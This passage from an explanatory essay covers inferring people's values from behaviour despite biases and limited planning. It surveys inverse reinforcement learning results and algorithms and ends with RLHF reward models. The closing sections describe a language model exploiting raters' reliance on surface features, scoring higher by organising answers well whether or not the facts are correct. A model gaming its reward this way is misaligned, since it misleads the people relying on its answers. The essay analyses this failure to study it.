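3. For the indifferent account, write a planner that always returns π, and set every reward to zero. For the flawless account, give a reward of 1 to whatever action π selects and 0 to every other action, and write a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Both also need only short instructions.
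4. Each account is therefore longer than the simplest pair by a small constant at most.

The reversed account is even easier to build. It puts a minus sign in front of the sensible reward function, and it uses the sensible planner with one added step that changes the sign back before planning. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so the reversed account is about as simple as the sensible one. Since both predict the same behaviour, no further observation can favour either.

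Mindermann and Armstrong also conjectured that the sensible account is more complex than the indifferent and flawless ones. They argued that it has to specify how large each mistake is, which the policy alone does not determine. People's judgements about mistakes also vary. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, they got different answers, and some people changed theirs after hearing an argument for the other side. The conjecture matters less than it may seem, because even if the sensible account were the simplest, the reversed one would be about as simple.

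These results depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character, but only if they already knew that account. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the flawless account. Its planner appears to need to check what the woman would do once for every action available to her, but an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* sketches a program that avoids the repetition. The paper also considers requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. An observer could meet that requirement without the sensible account by using the indifferent account for some situations and the flawless one for the rest.

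### Looking inside

A stronger objection is that two people can behave identically for different reasons, and an observer might find the reasons by examining how they think. Armstrong's informal post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a machine that presses one button until somebody flips a switch, and then presses another. The switch may override the machine's desire to press the first button, free it to press the second as it always wanted, or change what it wants. A reader replied that the machine has no values, any more than a retractable pen does. A chess computer is different, because it predicts the results of its moves and scores them.

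This is a good reply to the indifferent account. If a woman's brain compares possible outcomes before she chooses, she is not following a fixed programme. But an observer still has to interpret what they find inside her brain. Armstrong's example is a chess program that tries hard to keep its bishops. Its goal may be to keep them, or its goal may be to win and it overestimates how much bishops help. Similarly, a brain signal that is always strongest for the option a woman chooses could measure how much she wants that option or, if her planner works in reverse, how much she wants to avoid it. The post accepts that an observer might learn more from the brain's wiring, given further assumptions.

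### When the planner is rational but beliefs are hidden

Even if an observer sets these doubts aside and assumes that people choose rationally given their beliefs, people's choices do not settle what they value. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) recounts that economists met this problem before machine learning researchers did. Suppose a man rides a bus to the last stop every morning and swims in the pool there. If we ignore discounting, two reward functions explain this equally well.

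| | Staying at home | Boarding the bus | Riding to the last stop | Getting off early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values swimming | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Values boarding | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Under either one, the full ride is worth 10 in total, and getting off early or staying at home is worth 0. The general recipe is to attach any number h(s) to each situation s and define

new reward(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × h(s′) − h(s), summed over every situation s′ that could follow,

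where δ is the discount factor. In the bus example, h is 10 on the bus and 0 elsewhere. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the matching theorem: when the observer knows δ and the probabilities P, behaviour determines the reward function only up to such a change.

The ambiguity does no harm while the world stays the same, but Rawat and Rust note that the equivalent reward functions can make different predictions in a new environment. If the bus company moves the last stop to a car park, a man who values swimming has no reason to board. A system that inferred that he values the ride will still put him on the bus. Observers can resolve the ambiguity by watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments, or by knowing the reward of one action in every situation. Neither is enough when the planner is also unknown, because the reversed account fits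 behaviour in every environment.

Unknown beliefs also make it harder to infer values from choices. With ten situations and two actions in each, a complete record of someone's behaviour gives only ten probabilities, one for each situation. A reward for every action in every situation takes 20 numbers, and beliefs about where each action leads take another 180. Economists usually handle this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. That assumption is false for someone with poor foresight. Rawat and Rust also describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers made an assumption about values instead. They assumed that servers want only to win the game, which let them infer what the servers believed about the effect of each serve. An observer who sees only behaviour has to assume something about either beliefs or values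 to infer the other.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that a learned reward function can absorb the effects of beliefs and constraints that the observer leaves out. For example, if a commuter has never heard of a new, faster road, an observer who ignores this will infer that the commuter likes the old one.

The method can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers inferred the preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers repeat many journeys and soon learn how long they take, so their beliefs are probably fairly accurate. Success with routes is weaker evidence that the method would work for choices people rarely repeat, such as a career or a pension.

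### What a wrong planner costs

Mistaken assumptions about how a person plans can leave an observer worse off than making no inference. Suppose a student turns down an unpaid internship that leads to a good job. She looks only one step ahead, so she would turn it down whether or not she wanted the job. An observer who starts at even odds, and assumes that she plans to the end and makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, becomes 99 per cent sure that she does not want the job. If half of all such students do want it, this observer is confidently wrong about half of them. An observer who ignored her choice would do better by staying at even odds.

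*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports the same result in simulations. The researchers built planners with eight kinds of bias, including shortsightedness, optimism and hyperbolic discounting, and tried to infer reward functions from their behaviour. Treating a biased planner as rational apart from random noise (the Boltzmann choice rule) could produce worse estimates than the observer had before seeing any behaviour.

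When the observer knew the bias, however, biased behaviour was often more informative than perfect behaviour. In small random problems, seven of the eight biases made inference easier at some strength. In one simulation, a driver merging into traffic had one of four possible sets of priorities. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and gave the observer less than 1 per cent of the information needed to tell them apart. A driver who planned three steps ahead gave about half of it, because this driver went off the road to overtake only if speed mattered enough.

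Random noise can help for a similar reason. A perfectly consistent coffee drinker chooses coffee over tea every day, whether the preference is slight or strong. Someone who chooses coffee 60 per cent of the time probably has a weaker preference than someone who chooses it 95 per cent of the time, if the two are equally noisy.

An observer may not need to know the bias exactly. In many of their simulations, Chan and colleagues got better results by assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength than by assuming random noise, and even the wrong model of shortsightedness was better than none. But they simulated people because nobody can directly observe a real person's reward function. To infer it from behaviour, they would have needed the model of human error that they were trying to test.

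### Can small errors do great damage?

No model of a person will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct planner gives nearly correct values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result concerns choices from a continuous range, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. However closely the assumed planner matches the person's, the squared error in the inferred rewards can exceed half the largest error possible. Hong and colleagues constructed such a case by changing the person's behaviour only at the actions that the observer happened to see. This is unlikely in practice, because a driver who behaves unusually at 12.3 degrees would probably do so at 12.2 and 12.4 as well.

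The encouraging result excludes such cases:

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the true and assumed choice probabilities.

The value c measures how sharply a person's choices single out one set of rewards. If c is well above zero, every improvement in the planner lowers the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues found this pattern in simulations and in a game where ten people tried to land a spacecraft. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed short of the landing pad. As the assumed planner moved from a near-perfect player towards a model of these people, the estimate of where they were trying to land improved.

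This is somewhat reassuring for tasks with a clear goal, but the only value to infer was the position of the landing pad, and Hong and colleagues assumed throughout that the right model would single out one answer. The condition on c also fails for some of the limits that matter most. The student who looks one step ahead behaves the same however much she wants the job, so c is zero and the formula puts no bound on the error.

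Joar Skalse and Abate Alessandro studied the same question for inverse reinforcement learning in general. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they sought the exact conditions under which a wrong model of behaviour still leads to the right reward function. Their sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that no model in a wide class can guarantee accurate inference if the observer is even slightly wrong about the person's behaviour, their discount factor or the way the environment works. They discuss both such errors and the ambiguity of rewards in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

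A small error in the discount factor can reverse an observer's conclusion about whether someone likes something. Suppose a woman multiplies next year's rewards by 0.95. She can have 950 units of utility now, or 1,000 next year from a bank she likes. Her liking for the bank adds 1 unit today, so she favours it by 951 to 950. An observer who thinks the factor is 0.96 expects her to value next year's payment at 960. To explain why she favours the bank by only 1 unit, the observer concludes that she dislikes it by 9. If the stakes were ten times larger, the observer would conclude that she dislikes it by 99. Even a smaller overestimate of the discount factor would make her seem to dislike the bank if the stakes were large enough.

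Skalse and Abate's results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues. Skalse and Abate asked for a guarantee that covers every reward function, whereas Hong and colleagues limited the average error under conditions that exclude the worst cases. Developers have good reason to improve the planner if they can check those conditions. Otherwise, they don't know whether a better planner has brought the inferred values closer to the truth.

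### Does counting the cost of thinking help?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose resource rationality as the missing assumption. An observer would consider planners that make good use of limited computation, and treat those that need a lot of time or memory as less likely. This would let the observer allow for mistakes and give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. They suggest that this assumption, unlike a preference for simplicity, "may avoid" the problem that Mindermann and Armstrong found. They do not offer a proof, so the proposal is worth checking against each rival account.

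It does rule out the indifferent account. The value of computation is never positive for someone who values nothing, because no thought could lead to a better outcome, so if the woman stops to think about the digit of pi, she must care about something.

A preference for planners that use little computation if anything favours the account in which the woman chooses flawlessly, because someone who wants to do exactly what she does has no need to plan. To rule this account out, the observer has to restrict what people can value, for example by assuming that they care about outcomes and not about particular actions. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it is wrong for someone who values keeping a promise for its own sake.

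Limited computation does not exclude the reversed account either. Finding the worst of three flats takes the same comparisons as finding the best, so a planner that minimises utility needs as much computation as one that maximises it. The assumption that people think in order to get what they value does exclude this account. Resource-rational models build in that assumption, because they define a good use of computation as one that leads to better outcomes.

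An observer could try to infer the direction from how the woman treats effort. Suppose they know that she finds thinking unpleasant. If she sought what she disliked, she would think for as long as possible, but she stops early. If the same planner handles both effort and outcomes, she must be seeking good outcomes too. This argument replaces a general assumption about people with one known value, much as economists fix the reward of one action. But the observer still has to know that she dislikes mental effort, which some people enjoy when they do crosswords, and that her planner works in the same direction for both effort and outcomes.

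### Is the assumption acceptable?

Everyone who interprets another person's behaviour makes some version of this assumption. Asking people what they want does not avoid it. If the woman says she wants to keep her foot, an observer who takes the reversed account seriously can reply that she was trying to say the opposite of what she wants. Mindermann and Armstrong call assumptions of this kind normative assumptions. They argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, and behaviour alone could not produce this agreement. It is hard to see what helping someone would mean without assuming that their efforts are mostly aimed at what they value.

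The assumption is much less safe as a claim about every choice. For example, an observer who applied it to people who knowingly eat too much sugar would overstate how much they value sugar. Mindermann and Armstrong also point out that, to present a bias as a good use of computation, a theorist may have to appeal to the environment in which humans evolved. That presupposes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are not.

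A reader of Armstrong's post suggested a weaker assumption, that people learn. Suppose a toddler chooses between a cupcake and a cricket fifty times, eats the cricket at first, and by the end reliably eats the cupcake. An observer could treat the later choices as better evidence of what the toddler likes, without assuming that any single choice was rational. This approach would help little with one-off decisions, and it would give wrong answers about addictive drugs, which people may also choose more reliably with experience.

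Even if people think in order to get what they value, the observer may be unable to separate their values from their dislike of the effort of thinking. Suppose two women each accept the default pension fund without comparing it with the alternative. Spending an evening comparing them would raise the chance of picking the better fund from 50 to 90 per cent. One woman values getting the better fund at 10 and avoiding the evening's effort at 5, so comparing would gain her 4 on average and lose her 5. The other values them at 100 and 50, so she is also better off not comparing. If both value a concert at 10, the second woman cares ten times as much about her pension relative to concerts as the first does, but both accept the default.

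An observer could tell them apart with a choice that takes no effort. If an adviser offered to pick the better fund for them, the first woman would give up at most half a concert and the second up to five. But this works only if both women believe the adviser will pick well. If the second woman doubts it, she may offer as little as the first, and the observer will again mistake her belief about the adviser for a value.

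## Algorithms that infer goals and limits together

An observer who doesn't know a person's limits can estimate them together with the person's values, from the same choices. To do this, the observer has to decide which limits to consider. The observer also has to assume that people mostly try to get what they value, because otherwise any reward function would fit their choices.

### The common scheme

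The observer starts with a prior probability for each reward function R and each set of limits c, such as a planning depth and a discount rate. For every pair, a computer simulates a person with those values and limits, and works out how likely that person would be to act as the real one did:

P(R, c | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(c) × Π P(a_t | s_t, R, c), multiplied over every observed action a_t in situation s_t.

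Adding up the results for all sets of limits gives the probability of each reward function.

Suppose an observer starts at even odds both on whether the student who turned down an unpaid internship wants the good job it leads to, and on whether she looks one step ahead or plans to the end. The observer also assumes that she slips 1 per cent of the time. She then plays a game for money. Path A loses 70 pence and then gains 140, while path B gains 20 and then loses 20. She presumably prefers more money to less, so her choice of path reveals how far ahead she looks.

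| What the observer has seen | She wants the job | She looks one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| She declined the internship | 34% | 66% |
| She declined it, then chose path A | 2% | 2% |
| She declined it, then chose path B | 50% | 99% |

If she chose path A, she plans ahead, so she probably declined the internship because she doesn't want the job. If she chose path B, she would have declined it whether or not she wanted the job, so the observer returns to even odds. The observer could learn more by offering her the job itself, since she needs to look only one step ahead to value it.

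Most of the computation goes into simulating the planning. Suppose five outcomes matter to a person and each could have any of ten utilities. That makes 100,000 possible reward functions. With four planning depths and ten discount rates to consider as well, the computer has to simulate four million people, and each may have to plan for every situation that could arise.

### False beliefs and temptation

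Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied the scheme to people who have false beliefs and discount hyperbolically. In their main example, a woman walks across a grid of streets to find lunch. She passes up the nearer of two identical doughnut shops and heads for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, but stops at the second doughnut shop on the way. A consistent person who knew the streets would have gone to the nearer shop or walked on to the cafe.

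In a simplified version, doughnuts are worth 6 to her, and she divides each option's value by one plus the number of steps to it. The nearer doughnut shop is four steps away, the second is five and the cafe is seven. At the start, the nearer doughnuts count for 6/5 = 1.2, so she sets off for the cafe only if it is worth more than 8 × 1.2 = 9.6. At the door of the second shop, doughnuts count for the full 6 and the cafe is two steps away, so she stops only if the cafe is worth less than 3 × 6 = 18. Her walk therefore suggests that she values the cafe at between 9.6 and 18, which is more than she values the doughnuts she ate.

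Or she may not have known about the nearer shop, or may like the second one better. When Evans and colleagues gave people no background about the woman, both their algorithm and the people they asked rated these explanations above temptation. The algorithm did so because temptation explains the walk only if the cafe's value falls within a narrow range.

Evans and colleagues also showed 50 people three walks by the same person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the cafe. Their algorithm put the probability that the walker preferred the cafe at 59 per cent, whereas a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for the doughnuts. Of the 50 people, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. This suggests that people don't simply take the most frequent choice to be the preferred one, but it is too close to an even split to support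 the algorithm's answer. The walker was invented, so neither answer could be checked against real preferences.

### Goals behind failed plans

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who end up with outcomes they did not want, such as being locked out of the house, because they stop planning too soon. A simulated person searches for a plan until the search reaches a limit, carries out the partial plan, and then searches again. The limit varies at random, with very short and very long searches both unlikely.

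This also reduces the observer's work. The standard method, which assumes near-perfect planning, has to solve the whole problem for every possible goal before the person moves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead keep a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. As the person acts, their method gives more weight to the guesses that fit the actions and extends a plan only when it runs out. In a maze with about 100,000 situations, where a player collects gems from behind locked doors, the preparation took 3.3 seconds, compared with 55 minutes for the standard method.

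The table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first when three quarters of the way through. The last column is for a version of the standard method that was given all the players' paths in advance and concentrated its computation on them.

| Problem | Possible goals | Interrupted search | Standard method | Standard method with advance paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
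| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

In the gem and server problems, the standard method did no better than guessing because the computer had not finished working out the plans. Given the person's path in advance, which no observer would have in practice, it overtook interrupted search in all four problems. So at that stage, interrupted search had the advantage because it needed less computation, not because it modeled human limits more accurately. Earlier, a quarter of the way through, interrupted search was ahead of even the assisted version in three of the four problems.

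Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, added two kinds of mistake. A simulated person could confuse the goal itself, for example by spelling "paer" instead of "pear", or could carry out an action they didn't intend, such as dropping a block. In one maze, a player used up a key on the first of two doors and could no longer reach the red gem. Human observers and the algorithm both recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as that door opened. The standard method shifted its estimate towards the yellow gem, because it was the only one the player could still reach without a key.

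Across 16 such paths, the algorithm's judgements correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 observers. But Alanqary and colleagues chose the algorithm's settings to maximise this correlation. They also designed the paths to contain the mistakes the algorithm allows for, so the figure probably overstates how well the algorithm would interpret ordinary behaviour.

### How long does a person think?

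Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate a separate distribution of thinking time for each person or group. If n is the number of steps of thought, the probability of an action is

P(a | s) = Σ P(n | person) × P(a | s, R, stopping after n steps), summed over every n.

A single run can often cover every n, because many planning methods produce a usable answer at each step. One 20-step run gives the answers for all budgets from 1 to 20, while a separate run for each budget would take 210 steps in total.

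Thinking time explains some choices that the Boltzmann rule can't. Suppose a man walks to an orange star rather than a blue one, but goes to the blue star when the orange one is just as far away as before and the route to it is harder to find. Under the Boltzmann rule, only the value of each option matters, so the difficulty of the search should make no difference. An observer who realises that he didn't find the route to the orange star could help him with a hint about the first turning.

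Jacob and colleagues tested this on five simulated walkers in mazes, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. Their method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of moves, compared with 20 per cent for the Boltzmann rule. They attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards. If they are right, the algorithm learned the walkers' limits better than their values. But the walkers also chose partly at random, so even a perfect model would have missed some moves.

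In human chess games, the estimated thinking time was longer for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower formats. This is good evidence that the estimates measure something real, since the clock is independent of the model. The method correctly predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, only slightly more than the 43.6 per cent predicted with a fixed budget. The study couldn't show whether the method recovers values, because the researchers specified in advance that the goal was to win.

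### Learning the limits from data

All these algorithms need a list of possible limits, and people may have limits that nobody has listed. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who allowed only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a system trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

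Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such lists by training a neural network to act as the planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns the actions that a particular person would choose. Because any reward function could fit the person's behaviour, they needed a further assumption. In one version, the network first learned from 7,000 tasks in which they knew the person's reward function. In another, it first learned to plan perfectly and then adjusted to the person's behaviour.

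They tested both versions on simulated people with various biases, moving around a grid. To score each inferred reward function, they gave it to a perfect planner and measured how much of the maximum true reward the planner earned. Averaged over 12 kinds of people, the network that had learned from known rewards scored 89.5 per cent, and the one that started as a perfect planner scored 86.4. Networks that assumed Boltzmann noise or perfect choice scored 79.7 and 67.0 respectively.

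Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the accuracy lost because a neural network plans only approximately outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases. For people who chose perfectly, an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent and the learned planners about 87. But their results support this conclusion only where the exact planner was nearly right about how people choose. When people chose with Boltzmann noise, the same exact planner scored 8.7 per cent, while both learned planners scored over 90.

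### Estimating what a person failed to notice

Banerjee and colleagues turn the problem around. They assume that they know what a driver wants, and infer what the driver tends to overlook. The probability that the driver plans with a simplified picture C of the road is proportional to

exp(value of the picture + Σ w_i × number of objects of type i in C), summed over the types of object,

where w_i is the driver's bias towards noticing objects of type i, such as ice or traffic cones. Nobody can see which picture the driver formed, so the algorithm adds up over all of them:

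P(path | w) = Σ P(C | w) × P(path | planning with C), summed over every picture C.

It then looks for the biases that make the driver's actual path most probable.

Some biases are much easier to detect than others. Suppose noticing a patch of ice gains a driver 4 units of reward, after subtracting the effort of attending to it. With no bias the driver notices it 98 per cent of the time, and with a bias of −4 only half the time. If noticing a parked car gains 59 units, a driver with a bias of −50 still notices it more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so someone with a strong tendency to ignore parked cars would drive like anyone else. In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers, Banerjee and colleagues recovered biases about ice and cones well, but biases about parked cars less well.

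They also asked whether the standard method could explain inattention as an unusual taste. They simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice, then let the standard method fit a bonus for driving on ice, the discount rate and the amount of random noise. The best fit was poor. The original driver crossed two particular ice patches about equally often, while the fitted one mostly crossed only one of them and sometimes missed the destination. Behaviour can therefore help separate inattention from a taste for ice, but only if the observer allows just a few simple tastes, because a reward function of any shape could have matched the driver exactly.

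In a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. They recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each, the minimum their algorithm needed. They have not yet tested the algorithm on human drivers, whose attention shifts during a journey, whereas each simulated driver keeps the same picture of the scene throughout. The method also assumes that the reward function is known, so it can't infer whether a driver cares about skidding. Banerjee and colleagues suggest inferring rewards and biases together as a next step.

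### Letting foresight vary with the situation

Kim and colleagues infer both a reward function and a planning depth from human behaviour, and let the depth change from moment to moment. Their method, state-conditional adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (SC-AIRL), has three parts.

1. A single reward function for each participant, r(s, a), gives a value to every action in every situation.
2. Several policies share this reward function but differ in depth. In the road-crossing game the depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. Each policy learns from the rewards within its own depth, and uses a learned estimate for everything later.
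3. A small neural network called the router looks at the situation and gives each depth a weight.

"Adversarial" refers to how the reward function and the policies improve together. The researchers train a classifier to tell the participant's actions from those of the policies. It puts the probability that an action came from the participant at

exp(r(s, a)) / (exp(r(s, a)) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is how often the policies take that action. If the participant often steps forward where the policies rarely do, training raises the reward for stepping forward. The policies then learn to earn the new reward, which makes them harder to tell from the participant. The router plays no part until this is over. The researchers then fix the policies and choose the weights that best predict what the participant did:

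P(a | s) = Σ P(h | s) × π_h(a | s), summed over every depth h.

Suppose that, at a kerb with a car approaching, the 2-step policy has an 80 per cent chance of stepping forward and the 10-step policy has a 30 per cent chance. If the router gives the 2-step policy a weight of 0.4 and the 10-step policy a weight of 0.6, the predicted chance of stepping forward is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, or 50 per cent.

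Besides the 52 people in the road-crossing game, Kim and colleagues tested SC-AIRL on 47 people in a highway driving game from an earlier study. The table gives the share of actions that each model predicted correctly in street layouts and traffic scenarios that were kept out of the training data.

| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
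| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between attempts | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL, depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting depth depend on the situation improves prediction. SC-AIRL beat the model whose depth varies only between attempts by 3.0 and 4.3 percentage points. That model has as many parameters, so extra flexibility doesn't explain the whole gain. For pedestrians, though, using one fixed depth already gave most of the gain over the standard method.

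"Depth" here may not mean how far ahead a person thinks. Kim and colleagues show that depth would not affect what the policies learn if every policy's estimate of later rewards were exact. The policies differ because those estimates are imperfect, so depth measures how much a policy's training relied on them.

The links with personality are also weak. People whose depth varied more were less anxious, with a correlation of −0.30, but adjusting for their game scores weakened this to −0.23, which could easily have been chance. More impulsive drivers changed depth more when close to the car ahead, but the estimates of this change for individual drivers agreed poorly when the researchers retrained the model. Kim and colleagues suggest a better test, putting the same people under time pressure to see whether their estimated depth falls.

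### Better predictions, much the same values

SC-AIRL predicted actions much better than the standard method but found similar reward functions. The two methods' rewards correlated at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. When the researchers trained SC-AIRL twice from different random starting points, the two sets of rewards correlated at about 0.80 for pedestrians and 0.87 for drivers. Changing the assumed planner therefore altered the inferred values only slightly more than repeating the training did.

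The two methods may agree because the standard one already found roughly the right rewards, or because both make the same errors. Some evidence suggests that the rewards do more than restate what people did. Kim and colleagues divided the crossing game into ten kinds of situation. The inferred rewards favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten, although participants waited more often in six. This makes sense if people wanted to get across but could see a car coming. But the training also gave the policies a bonus for getting across and a penalty for collisions, so the researchers supplied part of the goal. They do not claim to have found participants' true rewards, and describe the result as a summary of what each participant values within one environment.

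Direct imitation, which has no reward function, predicted actions best. In the highway game, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision did equally well. The most accurate methods recover no values, so accuracy at predicting actions can't measure how well a method recovers them.

Shah and colleagues' simulations show how far apart the two can be. They tested predictions on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. For simulated people who chose perfectly, the results were:

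| Planner | Actions predicted correctly | Share of the possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learned network, no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learned network, starting as a perfect planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned network, trained on known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The model that best predicted people's actions recovered almost nothing of what they valued. Its planner and rewards were learned together from scratch, so the reward numbers could lead its own network to the right actions but be useless to any other planner. The exact planner predicted poorly partly because several actions were often equally good, and it could not predict which one a person would pick. Errors of that kind do no harm when the aim is to help the person.

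The same problem arises with real people, such as a smoker who wishes to quit. Evans and colleagues point out that a model could correctly predict that he will smoke tomorrow and still be wrong about what he values.

### How to test whether an algorithm has found someone's values

In the most direct test, researchers assign each player a goal, so they know what the player wants, and check whether the algorithm can infer it. In a pilot study with five people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm ranked the right goal first 79 per cent of the time in the gem mazes, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and 73 per cent of the time in the spelling task, compared with 20 per cent. These results are encouraging, but the group was very small, and players may also care about things other than the assigned goal, such as finishing quickly. Shah and colleagues also warn that people probably have different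 biases in different tasks, so success in a maze doesn't show that an algorithm could correctly infer what someone wants from their choice of pension.

Researchers can also test whether the inferred values still work in a new setting. Predicting actions in new surroundings isn't a sufficient test, since the planner with meaningless rewards did that best in Shah and colleagues' table. The rewards also have to work without the planner they were inferred with. In a simulation, researchers can test this by giving the rewards to a better planner and measuring the true reward it earns. With people, they can change the limit instead, for example by telling the student who declined the internship about the job. If she wants the job and declined because she looked only one step ahead, she should change her mind. If she doesn't want it, she should decline again. An algorithm that separates values from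 limits should predict her answer.

Researchers can do a similar check by running an algorithm on choices the same people make with and without a tight deadline. If the people want the same things both times, only the estimated limits should change. If the inferred rewards change too, the algorithm is probably attributing the effects of haste to a difference in values.

Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns people their goals, so researchers may have to ask people what they want. Attributing a man's smoking to temptation, as an algorithm might, implies that he would later be glad of help to quit, whereas attributing it to preference implies that he would resent the help. But his answer is also a piece of behaviour, which politeness or a poor memory could distort, and he may have got used to whatever happened. Researchers could reduce the problem of people getting used to the outcome by recording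 the algorithm's inference first and then offering help to a random half of the smokers. If the smokers who got help and those who didn't were equally content a year later, their contentment would be little evidence of whether the algorithm was right.

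## Human comparisons as training data for language models

Developers also train chatbots by asking people what they want. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a language model (a program that generates text) to produce the kind of answer raters prefer. Developers who use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), are inferring values from the choices of raters, whose time and foresight are as limited as anyone else's.

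### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF usually has three steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of such comparisons.
2. Developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the answers raters picked tend to score higher.
3. They adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores.

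The second step needs an assumption about how raters choose. Most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(rater picks A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' picks as probable as possible. If 73 per cent of raters pick A over B, for example, A should score ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 higher than B.

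This is the Boltzmann choice rule for two options, with r = β × U, so an answer's score combines how much raters value it (U) with how precisely they judge it (β). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers have extended the rule from actions to direct comparisons like these. The usual formula has no separate β, which amounts to assuming that every rater judges every question with the same precision. If that were true, β would only set the scale of the scores, which would do no harm.

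### Hard questions look unimportant

Precision varies because some differences are much harder to see than others. Everyone can see when one answer is more polite than another. But suppose one of two answers about a medicine contains a dangerous error that takes ten minutes to find, and raters have only two minutes. One rater in ten spots the error, and the rest see no difference and pick at random. The correct answer then wins 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 per cent of comparisons, close to the 50 per cent it would win if nobody cared about the error.

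| Advantage of the better answer | Value to raters | Precision β | Share who pick it | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden error | 2 | 0.1 | 55% | 0.2 |
| Politer tone | 0.5 | 1.5 | 68% | 0.75 |

These raters value correctness four times as much as politeness, but politeness raises the score nearly four times as much as correctness does. If the two effects are additive, a polite answer with the error scores 0.55 more than a blunt answer without it, although the raters value it 1.5 less. More comparisons would only make the estimate of the 55 per cent more precise.

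Developers could give each question its own β, but they couldn't tell from the choices alone whether a 55 per cent split comes from low precision or from a weak preference. To find out, they could give some raters the full ten minutes. If the share who pick the correct answer then rises to 95 per cent, the raters did care about the error, and the even split came from low precision.

### When raters judge by what they can check

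Raters who can't find an error may go by a feature they can check quickly, such as whether the answer is well organised or sounds confident, rather than pick at random. Someone using take-the-best would do the same. This is a sensible rule if people who write carefully also tend to get their facts right. But suppose the answer with the dangerous error is the better organised one, and the nine raters in ten who miss the error all pick it. The correct answer now wins only 10 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 lower than the dangerous one, which is the reverse of what the raters actually prefer.

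Training also makes the rule less reliable. A reward model fitted to these choices scores well-organised answers higher, so the language model can raise its score by organising every answer well, whether or not the facts are right. Good organisation then no longer helps raters tell correct answers from wrong ones. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

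### Advice that people rate before acting on it

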